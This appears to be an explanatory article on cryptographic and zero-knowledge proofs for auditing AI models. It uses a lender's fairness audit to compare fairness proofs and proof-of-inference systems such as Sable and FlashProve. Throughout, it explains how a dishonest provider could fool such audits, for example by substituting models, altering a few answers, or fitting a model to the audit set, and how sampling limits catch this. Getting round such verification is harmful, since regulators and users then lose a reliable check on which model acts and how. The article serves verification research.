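The verifier could redo the multiplication, but Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a faster check in 1977. The verifier multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers, say (3, 10), and compares the results modulo 101:

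- C × (3, 10) = (277, 629), which becomes (75, 23).
- B × (3, 10) = (75, 101), which becomes (75, 0).
- A × (75, 0) = (75, 225), which becomes (75, 23).

The two sides match. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22 in C, the first entry of C × (3, 10) would have been 287, or 85 modulo 101, and the verifier would have caught the error. The verifier would have missed it only if the second random number had been 0. Any wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1 in 101, or 1 in p for a larger prime p.

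The check saves a lot of work on large matrices. For two 5,120-by-5,120 matrices, it takes about 79 million multiplications, compared with about 134 billion to multiply them in the ordinary way.

The provider must not know the random numbers before it states C. If it knew that the verifier would pick (3, 10), it could replace the first row of C with (29, 19), which also gives 277.

The lender's auditor cannot use Freivalds' check in this form, because the verifier needs A and B. In a neural network, one of these matrices contains the secret weights, and the other often contains secret intermediate results.

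### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, removes the need to see the matrices. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single number. It suits neural networks because every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products.

Suppose an applicant's details are (3, 4, 1, 2), the lender's secret weights are (2, 1, 5, 3), and the lender claims that

2×3 + 1×4 + 5×1 + 3×2 = 21.

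The lender pairs neighbouring entries and draws a straight line through each pair. The line 2 − t has the value 2 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1, so it passes through the first two weights. The other pair of weights gives 5 − 2t, and the details give 3 + t and 1 + t. The lender multiplies the matching lines and adds the results:

(2 − t)(3 + t) + (5 − 2t)(1 + t) = 11 + 2t − 3t².

It sends the auditor only the right-hand side. The auditor checks that the values at t = 0 and t = 1, which are 11 and 10, add up to 21. The auditor then picks a random t, say 4, at which the polynomial equals −29. At t = 4 the lines give two shorter lists, (−2, −3) for the weights and (7, 5) for the details. The claim is now that multiplying these lists entry by entry and adding the products gives −29.

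The lender and the auditor repeat the procedure on the shorter lists. The lender sends the polynomial −14 − 3t + 2t². Its values at t = 0 and t = 1 are −14 and −15, which add up to −29 as they should. The auditor picks t = 3, where the polynomial equals −5. Each list has shrunk to one number, −5 for the weights and 1 for the details, and −5 × 1 = −5. The auditor can calculate the 1 from the applicant's details, so the lender only has to prove that the committed weights shrink to −5.

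A lender that claimed a false total, such as 22, would have to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of this degree agree for at most two values of t, so the lie survives each round with a probability of at most 2 in 101. In general the chance of accepting a false total is at most

(number of rounds × degree) / (number of values t can take).

Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Solberg draws t from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so the chance of missing a false sum of that length is about 3 in 10³⁶.

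In a network with many layers, the prover and verifier start with the output and work backwards. Each sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about one number calculated from that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how some proof systems chain these checks through the whole network. At the end, only claims about the original input and the committed weights remain to be checked.

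To prove the −5, the lender needs a more elaborate commitment than a single hash. In Solberg's version, the lender first encodes the weights as a list twice as long, so that changing one weight changes more than half of the entries. It arranges hashes of the entries in a tree and publishes the top hash, so that it can later reveal any entry and prove that the entry belongs to the list. It then shrinks the encoded list with the same random numbers, 4 and 3, and commits to each shorter version. The auditor asks for entries at random positions and checks that each version follows from the one before. If they all do, the final number is the −5 that the committed weights produce.

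### Checking the other steps against tables

Neural networks also contain steps that are hard to express as simple equations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains that expressing these steps faithfully can take so many equations that they often become the largest part of the work of producing the proof.

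The lender can instead use a public table that lists every permitted input with its correct output, and prove that each pair in its calculation appears there. It can prove comparisons the same way. Modulo 101, an approval means that the applicant's score minus the threshold is a number from 0 to 50, so the lender can prove the approval with a table of those numbers.

The lender can't point to the row it used without revealing the number it looked up. A method called LogUp avoids this by comparing two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the lender's calculation used 2, 3 and 2. The lender commits to these values and to the number of times each row occurs. The auditor then picks a random number, say 10, and the lender proves that

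1/(10 − 2) + 1/(10 − 3) + 1/(10 − 2) = 2/(10 − 2) + 1/(10 − 3).

Modulo 101, 1/8 is 38 and 1/7 is 29, so both sides equal 105, which reduces to 4. If the lender had replaced the 3 with a 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would have been 56.

This test fails if a forbidden value occurs exactly 101 times, because its fractions then add up to 101/(10 − 5), which is zero modulo 101. The same problem arises with larger primes. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, but proving a language model's computation on a 16,384-token text takes about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime and checks each group separately.

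The auditor also has to check the tables or compute them independently, because a lender that supplied its own table could change what the model does and still pass every lookup.

### Replacing the auditor's questions

In the exchange described so far, the auditor must pick each random number after the lender's latest message. The result convinces only the auditor, since an outsider can't know whether the two sides agreed on the numbers beforehand. The auditor would also have to repeat the exchange for every new proof.

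In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way for the prover to work alone. The lender calculates each question from a hash of the statement and everything it has sent up to that point:

next question = Hash(statement, all messages so far).

If the lender changes a message to suit a question, the question changes too. The lender can then save the whole exchange as a file, which anyone can check later by recalculating the hashes.

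A dishonest lender can still try one false message after another until it gets a convenient question. In the matrix example modulo 101, this would take only about 100 tries, so real systems need a far smaller error rate. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per try, treating the hash function as if its outputs were truly random. A dishonest lender that made 2⁶⁰ tries (about a billion billion) would then have at most a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success, or about 1 in 9 trillion.

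The hash replaces only the random questions inside the proof. The auditor still has to choose the audit set, and should reveal it only after the lender has committed to the model. *zkLLMPoT* follows this order with its test texts so that the provider can't tailor a model to them.

### The audit statement

Luck and colleagues give a general form for the statements that such audits prove. For the lender, everyone knows

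- c, the commitment to the model
- S, the audit set, with n_A applications from group A and n_B from group B
- τ, the tolerance.

Only the lender knows

- θ, the weights
- ρ, the random number in the commitment.

The lender proves that it knows θ and ρ for which both of these are true:

c = Commit(θ; ρ)

|(approvals in A) / n_A − (approvals in B) / n_B| ≤ τ.

The model with weights θ decides which applications in S to approve, so the proof covers each of those decisions as well as the final comparison. The model's general formula is also public. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which hides a network's weights but not its architecture.

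With 4,650 applications in each group and a tolerance of 5 points, the second condition is that the numbers of approvals differ by at most 232. If the audit set has the lender's true approval rates of 62% and 54%, it contains 2,883 approvals from group A and 2,511 from group B, a difference of 372. The statement is then false, so the lender can't prove it.

Even a valid proof covers only the gap in the audit set, so the usual margin of error still applies. To be 95% confident that the gap across all applications is within 5 points, the auditor must set τ at about 3.3 points. This puts the burden of proof on the lender, which may have to show a smaller gap than the law requires.

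The proof system needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the auditor always accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no lender with realistic computing power can make the auditor accept, except with negligible probability. Audits use a stronger version, knowledge soundness, under which the lender must actually know weights that fit the commitment.
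- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights.

Cryptographers show that a protocol is zero-knowledge by describing how someone without the weights could imitate the exchange. The imitator can choose the questions first and then invent answers that fit, as a cheating provider could with the row (29, 19). If nobody can tell the imitation from a real exchange, the real one can't have revealed anything about the weights. A cheating provider can't use this method in a real exchange, because the questions come after it has made its claim.

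The sumcheck example above is not zero-knowledge. The final −5 tells the auditor that

6w₁ − 8w₂ − 9w₃ + 12w₄ = −5,

and four such equations from different runs would usually reveal all four weights. To prevent this, the lender can commit to a random polynomial as well and run the check on a combination of the two, so that each message looks random. It also has to add random entries to the list of weights, so that the last number reveals nothing about the real ones.

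Many systems leave this protection out to save work. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge. Solberg acknowledges that *Sable* is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a random sample of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. An owner who wants to keep a model closed should therefore check that the proof system hides the weights, even if it is labelled "ZK".

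With full zero knowledge, the lender's auditor learns much less than from an ordinary audit. The proof shows only that the gap is within the tolerance, without revealing the size of the gap or any of the 9,300 decisions. This protects the lender from anyone who wants to train a surrogate on its answers, but it also prevents the auditor from looking through the refusals and noticing a problem that nobody thought to put in the statement.

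The lender can also keep the applications secret by committing to them instead of publishing them. It could then prove the gap without giving an outside auditor records of applicants' ethnicity, which European law may forbid it to share. But the auditor would need another way to confirm that the committed records describe real applicants and that the lender hasn't picked favourable ones.

### Proofs of a property, of training and of inference

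In an audit, the provider proves that its model has a particular property. The provider can use the same methods to prove how it trained a model or where a particular answer came from.

| Kind of proof | What the provider proves | What the lender could show with it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The committed model passes a stated test on a given audit set | The approval gap on 9,300 applications is at most 5 points |
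| Training | A stated training procedure, run on the committed data, produced the committed weights | The model learned from the loan records the lender committed to |
| Inference | The committed model produced this output from this input | This applicant's refusal came from the audited model |

Without a proof of inference, the lender could show the auditor a fair model and use a different one for its real decisions. Luck and colleagues describe a process in which the auditor approves a commitment, and the company then proves for each customer that the model behind that commitment produced the result. An applicant who receives such a proof can check that it refers to the approved commitment.

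Instead of a proof of a property, the auditor could ask for a proof of inference with each of the 9,300 answers. The lender could then no longer change 140 of those answers to hide its gap, and the auditor could calculate the gap directly. The auditor would see every decision, which is more useful for finding unexpected problems but reveals more about the model.

For a language model, the statement has to cover more than the weights and the input. Solberg includes the rule for when the model stops writing, because otherwise a provider could cut an answer short and still prove that the model had produced every word of it. The statement also fixes the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. They depend partly on a number the user supplies, so the provider can't generate many answers to the same request and send the one it likes best.

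A proof of training covers a much longer calculation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and for each step the provider has to prove that it ran the model on a batch of data, calculated the change to each weight, and applied it. In the method Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose, the provider first commits to the training data and uses a public source of random numbers to order the examples. It then proves each step and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

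After that, an auditor can send any function of the data and weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof that it computed the function correctly. For example, the auditor could ask whether the training data contain a particular copyrighted work, or what share of the lender's past loans went to group B. The auditor could not answer either question well by testing the model from outside.

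## What has been proved about models and what it costs

The computing a proof requires depends mostly on how much arithmetic it covers. If the lender's formula has 20 inputs, scoring an applicant takes 20 multiplications, while a large language model needs billions to process one word. By 2023 researchers could prove facts about very small models with a reasonable amount of computing. In 2026 they did so for language models with tens to hundreds of billions of weights, but proving such a model's output still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing it.

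### Proofs that a model is fair

Confidential-PROFITT, by Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, is for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple questions. According to *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the owner trains the tree with an algorithm designed to produce fair trees and then proves that it used that algorithm. The auditor never sees the tree and has to trust that the algorithm does produce fair ones.

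Yadav and colleagues' own system works on a finished neural network, however the owner trained it, and certifies one applicant at a time. The certificate is a distance: everyone whose details lie within that distance of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their group. Suppose the lender's formula included a penalty for group B:

log-odds = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 − 0.6 (for group B only)

The lender approves applicants whose log-odds are at least 0.405. An applicant with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 has log-odds of 2.5 as a member of A and 1.9 as a member of B. To find the distance to the nearest refusal, the lender divides the margin above 0.405 by √(0.5² + 2²), which is 2.06. The result is 1.016 for A and 0.725 for B, and the lender certifies the smaller number. The lender would approve an applicant with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.2 as a member of A (log-odds 0.9) but not as a member of B (log-odds 0.3),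 so it could not certify any distance for that applicant.

The networks in FairProof divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a simple formula like the lender's within each one. The owner searches outward from the applicant, region by region, until reaching the nearest boundary between approval and refusal. The number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so the proof covers only those the search visits. To save more work, the owner proves only that the boundary is at least a certain distance away.

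The experiments used tiny networks, with two hidden layers and 6 or 10 units in total. On German Credit, a standard collection of loan applications, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average without parallel computing and filled 43.5 kilobytes. At that speed, certificates for the 9,300 applicants in the lender's audit would take seven and a half days. Yadav and colleagues concede that the method may not be feasible for very large models. The certificate also means little if the applicant's group isn't an input to the model. A lender whose model relied on postcodes could certify a distance for every applicant and still have an approval gap of 8 points.

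*FairZK* (2025) describes a way to handle much larger models by not running them on any applicants at all. The proof uses only the weights and some summary figures about the population. The lender's original formula, without the penalty, shows why this can work. If x₁ is 0.4 higher on average in group A than in group B, and x₂ is 0.1 higher, the average log-odds differ by

0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4,

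whoever the individual applicants are. For a deep network, the weights and summary figures give only an upper limit on the unfairness. With this method, the researchers proved a limit for a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. A fair model could still fail such a test if the limit is loose, and the auditor needs some assurance that the summary figures are correct.

These proofs concern the model the owner committed to, which may not be the one its customers get. *OATH* (2024) addresses this by auditing answers that customers have already received. Each answer requires little extra communication, and the proofs that need the most computation come later, in an audit that checks a sample of past answers. The size of the sample hardly depends on how many answers there were. By the rule of three, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching a lender that falsified 1% of its answers,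 whether it had answered ten thousand applicants or ten million. *OATH* reports proofs 1,343 times as fast as earlier fairness proofs for neural networks and applies its method to networks with tens of millions of weights.

### Answering the auditor's own questions

Once a provider has proved how it trained a model, it can use ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, to answer any question about the data and weights, not only questions about fairness. The researchers calculated what several audits would cost at commercial cloud rates. Most of these audits examined a film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings by 6,040 people.

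| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Where does a film rank among all films, to within 5 percentage points? | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Does any of 1,020 training images of flowers resemble a copyright holder's image? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations differ if the provider had trained the model differently? | $8,456 |

The last audit costs so much because the provider has to prove two complete training runs. The researchers note that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit of an S&P 500 company. That comparison is too generous, since a financial audit covers a whole company and this audit covered a small recommender. An audit of the demographic make-up of the training data would cost the same as the copyright audit, about 10 cents per record.

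Proving a training step takes longer when the calculations use more precise numbers. For an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, proving one step on one image took 47.5 seconds with coarse numbers and 328 seconds with numbers eight times as fine. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds either way. With fine enough numbers, the classifiers were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than normally trained ones. A provider willing to lose up to 1 percentage point of accuracy could prove a training run for as little as $282, while the researchers estimated that the next cheapest method would cost at least $26,637. These costs are estimates because the researchers ran the training in full but only calculated what the proofs would cost.

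Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate jointly on data that none of them can read. A version that withstands cheating by the participants could require up to 5 petabytes of traffic to train an eight-layer network, at about $450,000 in network fees.

### Proofs of training

Other groups have proved only the training. *zkLLMPoT* compares its overhead with that of ZKAudit and three of these training-only systems. A proof of training by Sanjam Garg and colleagues works for logistic regression, the type of formula the lender uses. Kaizen, by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves the training steps of deep networks. Confidential-DPproof, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, proves that the training satisfied differential privacy.

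| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | A training run | 10 minutes, plus about an hour to commit |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | A training run with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 15 minutes |
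| *zkLLMPoT* | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | One evaluation on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |

The lender could therefore prove in an afternoon how it trained its formula, but a company with a modern neural network would need much longer. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take 102 days, and Kaizen's model is tiny by current standards.

The system in the last row proves facts about a finished model. It doesn't cover the training data or any training step, although its full name describes it as a proof of training. The provider commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the provider proves the committed model's loss on them. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually follow. An auditor can compare the average loss on texts about two groups of people, or look for a suspiciously low loss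 on one text, which suggests that the model memorised it. These audits are useful, but a provider could pass them with a model it had trained on stolen data.

The times are also estimates, because the researchers timed each type of operation separately, on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the results. Their figure of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights also relies on interpolation. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion weights, but the provider has to do this only once. Checking takes less than half a second.

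### From zkLLM to Sable

Proofs of inference for language models have improved quickly. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which could prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT proved the output of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepProve* that neither system proved a complete answer. They say that zkLLM dealt only with particular components, such as the softmax step, and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token. Several of them work for Lagrange Labs, the company behind DeepProve, so they have an interest in the comparison. But whether a proof is complete matters to an auditor, because the provider can cheat in any step the proof doesn't cover.

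DeepProve proves that a model generated every token of a text correctly. It does this after the text is finished, because a language model writes one token at a time and proving each step separately would repeat a great deal of work. It handles about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent open model from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

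Solberg's Sable works on a larger scale. Using one graphics processor, it proved the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 tokens a second. A text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. Solberg calculates that zkLLM needed 40 to 64 times as much time per weight and token. Proving the computation takes Sable 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens, and the proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices.

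Sable's main drawbacks are that its proofs are large and not zero-knowledge. One proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 135 mebibytes (about 141 megabytes). Because a proof can reveal some information about the weights, Sable suits open models and auditors whom the owner trusts with that information. Sable also requires an integer version of the model, which is less precise than the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The loss in practical ability may be smaller. On two related Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

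### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a defence against substituted models and attackers who alter a model's answers. FlashProve hides the weights, so it could in principle work for a closed model. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

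Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 17 billion. This reduces FlashProve's proving work, which grows with the number of weights in use rather than the total. FlashProve also keeps the weights in main memory and passes them to the graphics processor one layer at a time, so a single H100, a common data-centre chip, is enough. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the memory required as about 290 gigabytes.

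The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. The commitment keeps them hidden for only a limited number of proofs, enough for about 16 million requests if the provider proves them in batches of 24. After serving requests of up to 1,024 tokens, the provider can prove each one together with its answer. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 111 tokens a second in batches of 24, with each batch taking nearly four minutes. Proving a single request takes about a minute, at 17 tokens a second. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and the user can check it without a graphics processor in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

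Proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. This rises to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested, because ordinary inference becomes more efficient on a busy server and proving doesn't.

The speed of 111 tokens a second counts every token the proof has to process, and most of these may be the user's own text rather than the model's output. Solberg explains that a proof under the default settings confirms only one token of output, the one to which the model gives the highest probability. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard. Unlike Sable, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or whether the provider cut an answer short. This comparison comes from Sable's author, who has an interest in making Sable look better.

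| System | Model | Tokens processed per second | What a proof confirms | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | Every token of an answer | 1 to 3.7 seconds for the models tested |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | Every token, the sampling and the stopping point | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | One token by default | 17 seconds |

The teams used different hardware and text lengths, so their speeds can be compared only roughly. Solberg found that, per token and active weight, FlashProve was about as fast as Sable on ordinary models and 6 to 11 times faster on a mixture-of-experts model, even though FlashProve also hides the weights.

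FlashProve's other innovation is how its makers checked it. They wrote the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs, and used it to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. A faster C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, agreed with the slow one on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

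### The cost of proving 9,300 loan decisions

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model the size of Maverick. The model reads an application of about 1,000 tokens and answers with a single token, "approve" or "refuse", so FlashProve's default proof covers the whole decision. At 110 tokens a second, proving all 9,300 decisions in the audit takes

9,300 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 86,600 seconds, or 24 hours on one H100.

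Making the decisions would take about 20 minutes of GPU time. If renting an H100 with enough memory costs $3 an hour, the proofs would cost the lender about $72. They would total 9,300 × 18.78 megabytes, or 175 gigabytes.

The auditor would need about 44 hours to check the proofs one after another at 17 seconds each. Using 24 threads for one proof saves only 4 seconds over using one, so an auditor with enough memory could instead check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, and finish in a little over two hours.

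The auditor may not need all the proofs. The lender could commit to its 9,300 answers first and learn only afterwards which ones it must prove. If it had falsified 140 of them to hide 3 points of its gap, 200 randomly chosen proofs would expose at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 140 / 9,300)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

| | All 9,300 decisions | 200 random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Proving on one H100 | 24 hours | 31 minutes |
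| Size of the proofs | 175 GB | 3.8 GB |
| Checking one after another | 44 hours | 57 minutes |

If the lender had changed only 62 answers, enough to bring the measured gap down to 6.7 points, the auditor would need about 450 proofs. This is much better than using past decisions as verification queries, because the auditor doesn't have to collect true answers from applicants and the lender can't recognise the cases in advance.

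The same approach would make proofs practical in daily use. A provider that proved one request in 1,000 would need only about 7% more computing power. If it secretly answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model, 29 random proofs would probably catch it. At that rate, 29 proofs would take about 29,000 requests. An outsider or a public source of random numbers would have to pick which requests to prove after the provider had sent its answers.

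The lender's real formula doesn't require this much computation. Scoring all 9,300 applicants takes 186,000 multiplications, while Maverick uses about 17 billion weights for a single token.

### Checking only part of the calculation

A provider can also save work by proving less about each answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider records every intermediate number of the calculation and commits to the whole record with a tree of hashes. The checker then asks to see a few entries along randomly chosen paths through the network and tests whether they are consistent with each other. This reduced the proving time from minutes to milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and on a small image classifier.

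The guarantee is weaker because the checker misses a false number unless a path runs through it. If the provider ran a different model, there would be mismatches almost everywhere, so a few paths should expose it. But suppose the provider changes one of the 4,096 numbers in a middle layer, by enough to reverse the decision, and computes everything after it correctly. A path that passes through one random number per layer would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change, and even 1,000 paths would have only a 22% chance. A full proof would catch either kind of cheating with near certainty. Opening an entry also shows it to the checker, so the owner of a closed model would need further protection for the weights.

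Another route is to hide the user's data from the provider in ways that also make cheating harder. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes two such protocols. One was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama-2-7B. According to the paper, it withstands many kinds of attack but doesn't give the same guarantee as a zero-knowledge proof.

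The best method depends on how often the auditor needs evidence. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for building such proofs into a company's software, and applies it to auditing financial risk. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, when the parties want to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence that others can check later. For a constant stream of decisions, it recommends proving only a sample, or using trusted hardware if the parties are willing to rely on the chip. Full proofs therefore suit the lender's yearly audit, while its daily decisions call for sampling or trusted hardware.

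### Use in real audits

The published tests of FairProof, ZKAudit, Sable and FlashProve used public datasets or open models, and none was part of a regulator's audit. A regulator may have used such a proof in a confidential case. But Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype, and FlashProve's 1,024-token limit excludes most of the ways companies use language models.

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described zero-knowledge proofs as requiring too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of weights, and proposed protected hardware instead. By November, Sable could prove a request to a model of that size for a few cents.

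The first widespread use of such proofs may be to show which version of a model is running. Participants at a 2026 workshop on verifying AI considered this feasible with current methods and commercially useful, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Customers could then tell whether outside evaluators' results still apply to the model they are using. Developers also have a reason to want such proofs, which would reveal whether an insider or an intruder had tampered with a model in use. Razzaq lists two other uses that Anthropic has in mind for regulators: ensuring that companies serve only approved models, and confirming that data centres are answering users' requests, which could help enforce limits on the pace of AI development.

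## What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the lender gives the regulator a valid proof that its approval gap is at most 3.3 points. The proof covers one committed model and 9,300 applications. But the lender will decide other people's applications, it may run a slightly different version of the model, and its staff can overrule the model's decisions.

### Fresh cases after the commitment

A model can pass on the audit set and still fail on other cases from the same population. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could certify a model with over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on fresh data. They found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography still works in such a case, because the model did pass on the applications named in the statement and the proof covers only those.

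The repair is to do three things in a fixed order:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws new cases at random from the population and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on those cases.

The lender can't fit the model to cases it hasn't seen, so the result is evidence about the whole population. Luck and colleagues define what a secure audit must guarantee, and prove that the procedure meets the definition if the commitment and the proof system are secure. As before, the commitment must be binding and the audit zero-knowledge, but the other two requirements now concern the whole population:

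- **Completeness:** an honest provider whose model has the property across the population passes, except with a small probability.
- **Relaxed knowledge soundness:** if the committed model misses the property by more than a stated margin, the audit fails with high probability, whatever the provider does.

The auditor needs the margin because they see only a sample. Suppose the claim is that the lender's system misreads the applicant's income on at most 3% of forms. With a margin δ of 1 percentage point, the auditor passes the system if it misreads at most 4% of the sampled forms.

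| True error rate | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| At most 3% | Almost certainly a pass |
| Between 3% and 5% | Could go either way |
| Above 5% | Almost certainly a failure |

For a sample of n forms, the chance of a wrong result in the top or bottom row is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 40,000 forms this is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. A pass therefore guarantees a true error rate of at most 5%, but only a lender at 3% or below can be nearly sure of passing. Luck and colleagues work out a similar version for the demographic parity gap.

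These probabilities are for a single attempt. If a bad model has a 0.1% chance of passing, a lender that submits 100 bad models, each tested on fresh cases, has a nearly 10% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor should record every commitment and limit the number of attempts. The auditor also can't safely reuse the cases, because the lender has already seen them.

Applications that arrive after the commitment are the lender's obvious source of fresh cases. The auditor would need an independent record of them, because the lender could otherwise leave some out. The result would also describe only the applicants of that period, and a recession could change who applies.

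FairProof and OATH don't depend on a separate audit set in the same way, because they check decisions that customers receive. Luck and colleagues rate both as resistant to the problem, but note that the guarantees cover only the decisions checked. Their own repair doesn't work for Confidential-DPproof, which proves how a provider trained a model, because the provider chooses the training data. They suggest that the people in the data could sign their records so the provider could prove where the records came from, but leave an efficient method to future research.

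### The model proved and the model served

FlashProve and Sable prove the output of an integer version of a model, which doesn't always produce the same words as the 16-bit version most providers serve. Solberg reports how often the two versions differ on the most likely next token in passages from Wikipedia. The last column of the table below is the chance that they agree on ten tokens in a row, if disagreements are independent.

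| System | Positions with a different token | Ten tokens in a row agree |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, first set of texts | 6.8% | 49% |
| FlashProve, second set of texts | 9.4% | 37% |
| Sable, on Qwen2.5-32B | 13.7% | 23% |

The researchers tested different models, so these figures don't show which system is more faithful. The figures probably also overstate the problem for a plain "approve" or "refuse", since an encyclopedia article has many places where several words fit about equally well. Long answers are more vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead a model into a different chain of reasoning and affect its accuracy.

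Even rare disagreements between the two versions could matter to the lender's regulator. If they disagree on 2% of applications in each group, their approval gaps can differ by up to 4 points. The lender could then prove that the integer version has a gap of 3.3 points while the version it uses has a gap of 7.3.

The simplest remedy is to use the integer version for real decisions. Customers then get the model the proof covers, including any accuracy lost in the conversion to integers. Solberg wrote software that serves Sable's integer version. It generates text slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the same model when serving one user at a time, and at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 users at once.

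*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the ordinary calculation instead. The provider's software records intermediate results while the model answers. Afterwards, the provider proves a random selection of small pieces of the calculation, each of which must match a reference result within a rounding tolerance fixed in advance. Each piece starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding differences don't build up across pieces.

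The price is a weaker guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong, or choose just under half of the tokens improperly, and still pass. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song allows for a dishonest provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, so catching a share of one half takes 105 checks in each of three pools:

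2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about 1 in 2 trillion for each pool.

Stricter limits take more checks and make the proof more expensive.

| Smallest bad share the proof is designed to catch | Checks in all three pools | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song chose the defaults with common ways of saving money in mind. For example, a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model makes nearly the whole calculation wrong. That reasoning works for substituted models but not for a loan decision. If the lender's model writes a letter of 200 tokens and the lender changes only the token "approved", the change affects 0.5% of the letter, far below the strictest limit in the table. The auditor should ask for an exact proof of the token that contains the decision.

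### What the commitment covers

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a proof of inference ties an answer to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model, and doesn't show how much computation the provider did. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from them and check that it matches. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so the commitment is only as informative as the tests they have run on the model behind it. Evaluators should therefore publish the commitment with their results and ask for proofs that the committed model produced the answers they tested.

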